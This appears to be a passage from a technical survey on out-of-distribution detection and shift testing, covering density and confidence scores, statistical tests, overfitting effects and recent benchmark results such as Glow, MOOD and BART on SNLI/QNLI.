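Li and colleagues extend the criticism to density. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is foreign depend on the ratio of its density among foreign inputs to its density under p, and p alone does not determine that ratio. In one example, familiar inputs follow N(0, 1) and foreign inputs follow N(2, 1). Ranking inputs by their true density under p gives an AUROC of 0.855. Ranking them by their density under a badly wrong model, N(μ, 1) with μ far below zero, gives 0.921, because that model ranks larger values as more foreign.

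The argument about what the scores measure is convincing, but the scores can still be useful. A hospital deciding which diagnoses to review should flag an ambiguous film even if it is familiar, and low confidence is a sensible criterion for that. Li and colleagues also use a linear classifier, trained on both familiar and foreign features, to estimate the unavoidable error of feature-based methods. A non-linear detector could do better, so the true unavoidable error may be lower than their estimate.

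Under their preferred question, a detector can flag inputs that are not foreign in the ordinary sense. In the all-cat deployment, cats are ten times as common as in the training data, so given equal numbers of training and deployment images, the probability that a cat came from deployment is 10/11. A detector that correctly estimated this probability would flag every cat.

Flawed benchmarks also cause some of the reported failures. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found a benchmark that included one of the training classes among its "foreign" images. Removing that class raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper still agrees with Li and colleagues that detectors do worse than classifiers with access to foreign examples.

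### Combining single-input scores into a test for shift

An analyst can turn any single-input score into a test for shift by comparing its values on held-out old inputs with its values on new ones. The simplest way is to count the flagged inputs in each set. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses more of the data by finding the value at which the shares of old and new scores below it differ most. Ginsberg and colleagues cite Rabanser and co-authors, who applied this test to each of a classifier's softmax outputs and detected several artificial image shifts with about 200 examples.

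The earlier z-score of 4.4 is correct only if the detector's 5% flag rate on old inputs is known exactly. If that rate was estimated from 50 flags on 1,000 held-out old inputs, the estimate has its own sampling error, and comparing 80 flags with 50 gives a z-score of only 2.7.

Reducing each input to one number can also hide a shift. If the classifier is equally confident about all ten animals, its maximum softmax probabilities have the same distribution on the all-cat sample as on the training distribution. A test on those maximums could not detect the shift with any amount of data, although a test on the probability of "cat" would detect it easily. Nalisnick and colleagues had the same problem with PixelCNN, a generative model they had trained on pictures of clothes. Tests on its log densities flagged at most 1% of batches of 25 images of letters, while a maximum mean discrepancy test that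 also used the images flagged all of them.

Comparing risks with true labels can detect a change in the labelling rule, which tests on single-input scores cannot. It also measures how much a shift changes the loss, whereas a rise in the flag rate from 5% to 8% could accompany a higher, lower or unchanged error rate. However, single-input scores need no deployment labels and can detect some shifts that leave the risk unchanged.

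### A model's own loss as a score

Computing a classifier's loss on a new film requires the diagnosis, but a generative model's loss, −log p(x), depends only on the input. This loss is the same as the density score, and overfitting distorts it as it does any training loss.

Glow's average loss on CIFAR-10 was 3.386 bits per dimension for training images and 3.464 for test images, a gap of about 240 bits per image. By this score, images of house numbers look the most familiar, followed by the training images and then the test images, even though the test images come from the training distribution. Overfitting explains only the gap between training and test images. The house numbers had the lowest loss throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have corrected the ranking.

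Overfitting can cause many false alarms in the cell model. With 50 cells, 100 patients and normal noise of variance 4, the squared error averages 2 on the training patients and 6 on fresh ones. A threshold that flags 5% of the training patients flags 26% of the fresh ones. Among 1,000 fresh patients, the analyst expects 50 flags but gets about 258, which gives a z-score of about 30 even though there is no shift. If the model interpolates, every training loss is zero, so the detector flags every fresh patient.

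Setting the threshold on held-out patients restores the 5% rate, and Nalisnick and colleagues used held-out images in their typicality test for this reason. But it does not improve the model's predictions. Suppose a foreign group's values average 6 units above the familiar mean for their cell. With the threshold set on held-out data, the overfitted model flags 69% of the group, while a model that used the true cell means would flag 85%.

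### Recent benchmark results

Detectors still do poorly when foreign inputs resemble familiar ones. *BootOOD* (2025), a paper on a new training method, notes that scores computed from an existing classifier often stop improving on benchmarks with such inputs. Li and colleagues tested 14 image models trained on ImageNet and found that, with thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images, confidence-based scores also accepted more than 60% of foreign ones on average.

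Results were worse outside photography. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors on models that predict material properties. Across 264 settings, every detector without supervised training had a median AUROC within 0.01 of chance. Distance scores did best, but even choosing the best distance detector for each setting gave an average AUROC of only 0.553, which is optimistic because the choice used the test results. Supervised probes averaged about 0.54, so the choice of score is not the only difficulty.

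Li and colleagues also tested a version of BART, a 2020 language model, trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was 96.3% accurate on familiar data. At thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar examples, confidence-based scores accepted more than 95% of examples from a second dataset, SNLI, and more than 92% from a third, QNLI. A random score would accept 95% of examples from any dataset, so confidence provided almost no information about which dataset an example came from.

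SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so accepting its examples may be harmless if the model classifies them well. But QNLI is a different task, deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and the model's confidence gives little warning that it is being used on a task it was not trained for.
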